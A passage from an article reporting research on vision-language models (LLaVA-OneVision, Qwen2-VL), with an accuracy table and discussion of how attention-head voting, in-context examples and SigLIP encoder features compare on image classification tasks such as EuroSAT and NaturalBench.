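| LLaVA-OneVision, flowers | 83.2 | 63.8 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, birds | 85.3 | 60.6 | 91.8 | 97.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, EuroSAT | 54.7 | 29.4 | 72.9 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2-VL, flowers | 93.7 | 59.4 | 97.1 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2-VL, birds | 93.2 | 48.4 | 95.0 | 98.7 |

Examples in the prompt lowered accuracy in all six cases, by 19 to 45 points. Mitra and colleagues suspect that training on instructions weakens a model's ability to learn from examples. The comparison with the vote is uneven, because the prompts contained four examples, while the attention heads that voted had about 20 per category. Still, the information was available at the position where the model starts its answer, and a simple average could extract it. So when examples in the prompt fail to help, as they did on Camelyon17, that is weak evidence that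 the visual features are missing.

The information may already be usable before it reaches the heads. On EuroSAT, the same averaging method reached 88.2% with features from SigLIP, the encoder that LLaVA-OneVision's own encoder was initialised from. The language model added nothing to what such an encoder supplies for recognising satellite images. It did help on NaturalBench, where a model earns credit only if it answers two questions correctly for each of two similar photographs. The heads scored 35.1%, compared with 6.8% for the better of two methods using SigLIP's features, presumably because the heads combine the image with the question.

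Like the probes, the vote used labelled examples that weren't available for the written answers. None of the tasks used medical images, and outside researchers can't apply the method to GPT-4 or Gemini.
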